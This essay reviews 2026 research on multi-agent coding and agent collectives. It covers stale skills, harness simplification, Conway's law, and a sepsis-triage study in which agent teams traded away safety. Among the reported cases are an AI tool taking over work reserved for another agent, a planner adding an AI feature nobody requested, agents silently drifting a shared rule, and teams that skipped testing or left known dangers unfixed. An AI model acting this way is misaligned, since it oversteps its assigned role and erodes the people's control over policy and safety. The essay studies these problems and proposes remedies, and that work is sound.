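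Adding one sentence that told the agents to follow existing code when it disagreed with the documentation raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. That instruction is right when the documentation is outdated, as it was in all 40 programs. It would be wrong if the welfare office had written that a blank income box is a missing answer while the old code still treated it as zero. The agents would then copy the old code's mistake into new code instead of following the office's policy.

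### Skills that go stale or drift

A stored skill can become wrong when something outside it changes, such as a web service, a data format or a law. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, built a tool that extracts a skill's assumptions about its surroundings and checks whether they still hold. When they ran it on 49 real skills, it found some that were already out of date, and by a conservative count 86% of its warnings were correct. It detected at most 76% of the known changes in tests.

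Such checks matter because a stale skill may not produce an error. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that systems which repair a skill after it fails have no failure to respond to in that case. If the welfare office raised its income limit and a stored procedure kept the old one, the procedure would run without an error and refuse people who now qualify. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, most current systems do not try to detect such changes in advance.

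Skills can also change too easily. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes an agent that kept editing a rule for extracting numbers from documents. Each edit suited the latest case, but the agent could not see the earlier cases behind the rule, so the rule gradually shifted. When the researchers linked the rule to its past cases, another agent could separate two stable rules: leaving out units that the question had already specified, and keeping currency symbols that appeared in the document. Without such links, a dozen reasonable edits could change a collective's policy even though no one meant to change it.

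*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) argues that a skill depends on its author's idea of a good result as well as on a procedure, and that a library nobody updates preserves that idea while the tasks change. In the welfare office, a skill for "clearing" applications might count a refusal as a success because its author was measuring speed.

### Harness parts that a new model no longer needs

Harnesses provide the clearest cases of people finding and removing old assumptions. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that a harness is built on assumptions about what a model can't do by itself, which become outdated as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish a task when it was running out of context, so Anthropic's engineers changed the harness to clear the context and start a fresh agent with a handover note. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, no longer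 hurried, so the resets had become what Anthropic calls "dead weight".

Another engineer at Anthropic describes trying to simplify a harness in which one agent planned an application, one built it in stages and one tested the result. He first removed a lot at once, but the harness performed worse and he found it hard to tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time. With Claude Opus 4.6, he could stop dividing the building work into stages, but the planner was still useful, and the tester helped only on tasks near the limit of the model's ability.

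This is the familiar problem with legacy code, but it arose within months, while the author was still there. He had a strong reason to persist, because the harness had cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent in an earlier comparison. The limit of 200 applications adds nothing to the office's computing bill, so someone looking for expensive parts would miss it.

Dai (2026), in *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, read the code and history of three open harnesses and found both simplification and growth. The developers of one harness removed its planning component from the default setup and kept it only in the settings for one model. Another harness, which its developers advertise as minimal, had acquired a long catalogue of different models' quirks. Naming the model that a workaround was written for preserves part of the reason for it, since anyone can see that the workaround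 may be unnecessary once that model is gone.

### Large programs and Conway's law

In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch, working in parallel on shared files. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, for $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

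That is about 125 sessions for each of the 16 agents, so most of the work continued what earlier sessions had left in the files. However, Carlini set the overall goal, and it is easy to tell whether Linux has been built successfully, whereas a welfare office has no such test for whether its income limit is fair. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarizes a review of the code by compiler expert Chris Lattner, who concluded that design and stewardship matter more when machines do the implementation.

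Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes how a team at OpenAI used the company's Codex agent to write an entire product, including the tests, documentation and internal tools. A commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, reports that the product had more than a million lines after five months. When agents write both a program and its tests, the same mistaken assumption can enter both, and the tests then fail when someone corrects the mistake.

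Researchers disagree about whether Conway's law applies to such projects. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* that people divide software into parts, and teams into matching groups, largely because human working memory is small. A model can take in far more text at once than a person can, but it has no lasting memory of its own. In their view, giving agents roles such as "product manager" and "tester" imposes a human limit on the agents and forces them to pass on what they know in short messages. They would rather have agents coordinate through traces left in a shared environment, somewhat as ants follow scent trails. They accept that dividing software into parts also makes it easier to check and shows who is responsible for what.

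Their paper, which offers an argument but no experiment, also gives a reason to expect more opaque rules. Suppose one part of a program sends decimal numbers and another accepts only whole ones. Two human teams might discuss what the number means, but an agent that sees only its own part may add a conversion that removes the error, and later agents will build on it. In the welfare office, that conversion could decide whether an income of 999.60 counts as 1,000.

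Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, tested what happens when agents can't discuss such things. He gave each of 51 small programming tasks either to one agent or to two agents that wrote alternate functions without communicating. He then removed detail from the specification in steps and measured the share of tests the code passed.

| What the specification contained | One agent | Two agents |
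|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the functions' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Less detail hurt the single agent and the pair by a similar amount, and the pair scored about 30 points lower at every level of detail. Part of that gap comes from the design of the experiment. Chacón Sartori told one agent in the pair to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, so that they would clash. The single agent had no such instruction and, unlike the pair, could see how the program set up its data. In a further test, coordination accounted for 16 points and the hidden information for 11. Agents on the same model often make the same default choices, so an ordinary pair might clash less.

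In a follow-up, two agents wrote their halves from names and inputs alone, and a third agent combined them. When the third agent had the full specification, its version passed 88.9% of tests, about the same as a single agent alone. Giving it a list of the conflicts between the two halves did not help. The third agent needed to know what the program was supposed to do, though it may have reached 88.9% partly by rewriting the halves from the specification.

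These results support the premise of Conway's argument, that parts fit together only if their makers share decisions. They don't test his conclusion about structure, because the experimenter had already divided the functions. *Arbiter* (2026) comes closer to testing it. It finds contradictions in Claude Code's standing instructions to the model, such as between the instructions for its to-do list and those for saving changes, and suggests that separate teams wrote them. That would be an example of Conway's law among the people who build a harness, but *Arbiter* infers the separate teams only from the text of the instructions.

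There is also weak evidence that agents don't keep to a structure people give them. In *The Role Specialization Model (RSM)*, Fernández-y-Fernández and Aguilar Cisneros (2026) assigned roles to three AI tools on a small project. One tool took over restructuring work that they had reserved for another, and the person in charge let it continue because switching would have taken effort. To test whether the way agents communicate shapes the software they build, researchers could have the same model build the same program under several communication patterns and compare how the parts of each result depend on one another.

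### A safety goal in writing

Although the collective in the bank example picks up a goal that nobody wanted, a written document can also help a collective keep a goal that people want. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

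The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient even if the program treated no one without sepsis. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide how far to miss each one.

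Teams generally chose a less safe balance than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. With the two weakest models, the gaps were one and five points. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's general ability did not predict how its teams would behave.

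The researchers tried several remedies. In one, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work, and gave it to the programmers along with their tasks. In another, the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system, with permission to change any file. Averaged across the five models, these were the gains in sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team:

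| Change to the team | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Safety specification | 15 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Both | 32 |

The effect of the specification alone varied between models, and only the combination worked reliably. Srinivasan and colleagues used a model to classify the agents' actions and found that ordinary teams were less likely to test the complete program or to fix a danger they had discovered. A safety lead largely corrected this. The specification did not make testing more common, and the researchers infer that it made each programmer more cautious within its own part.

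This fits Conway's reasoning better than the programming experiment does. The manager had divided the work into eight parts, and safety depended on all of them together, so no one was responsible for it. The programmers learned from the document what the whole system was for, but only an agent with authority over the whole system could act on it.

The teams wrote a new specification in every run, and the agents that used it worked at the same time as its author. The experiment therefore shows that a document can carry a goal from one agent to eight others during a project, but not that the goal would survive a year of edits or a change of model. The experiment also used only Anthropic models, five in total.

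### Which artifacts carry goals

Most of what agents leave for each other concerns methods, such as which tool to use, where files are and how to run the tests. There is good evidence that these methods persist. Agents follow them closely, people rarely delete individual ones, and outdated ones override current code.

Artifacts that define success are more likely to carry goals. In Anthropic's three-agent harness, for example, the engineer asked for a program for making retro video games, with editors for levels and characters. He had separately instructed the planning agent to look for ways to add AI features to whatever it planned. The agent's specification included an AI-assisted level designer, and the finished program had Anthropic's model built in. Someone who later read only the specification would think the customer had wanted the AI feature. In the same engineer's web design work,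 a grading criterion that mentioned "museum quality" pushed the designs towards a particular look, which he had not fully expected.

In both cases the author was present and could trace the result to his own words. The full sequence in the bank example, in which the reason for a temporary limit is lost and later agents start protecting it, is still a conjecture. Each step is plausible, but none of these studies followed a rule through all of them or from one generation of models to the next. Gloaguen and colleagues date the standard format for these files to August 2025, so nobody can yet say which instructions will last for decades.

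*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving every rule an owner, a reason, an occasion for review and a condition for deleting it. The limit of 200 payments, for example, would be deleted if the bank accepted a 201st, which an agent could test in a minute.

A safety rule is harder to treat this way. If it works, the accident it guards against doesn't happen, so an agent reviewing the records will find no recent failure to justify keeping it, just as with an obsolete limit. Chakrabarti therefore advises keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety instructions from automatic removal, so somebody has to mark those instructions while the reason for them is still known.
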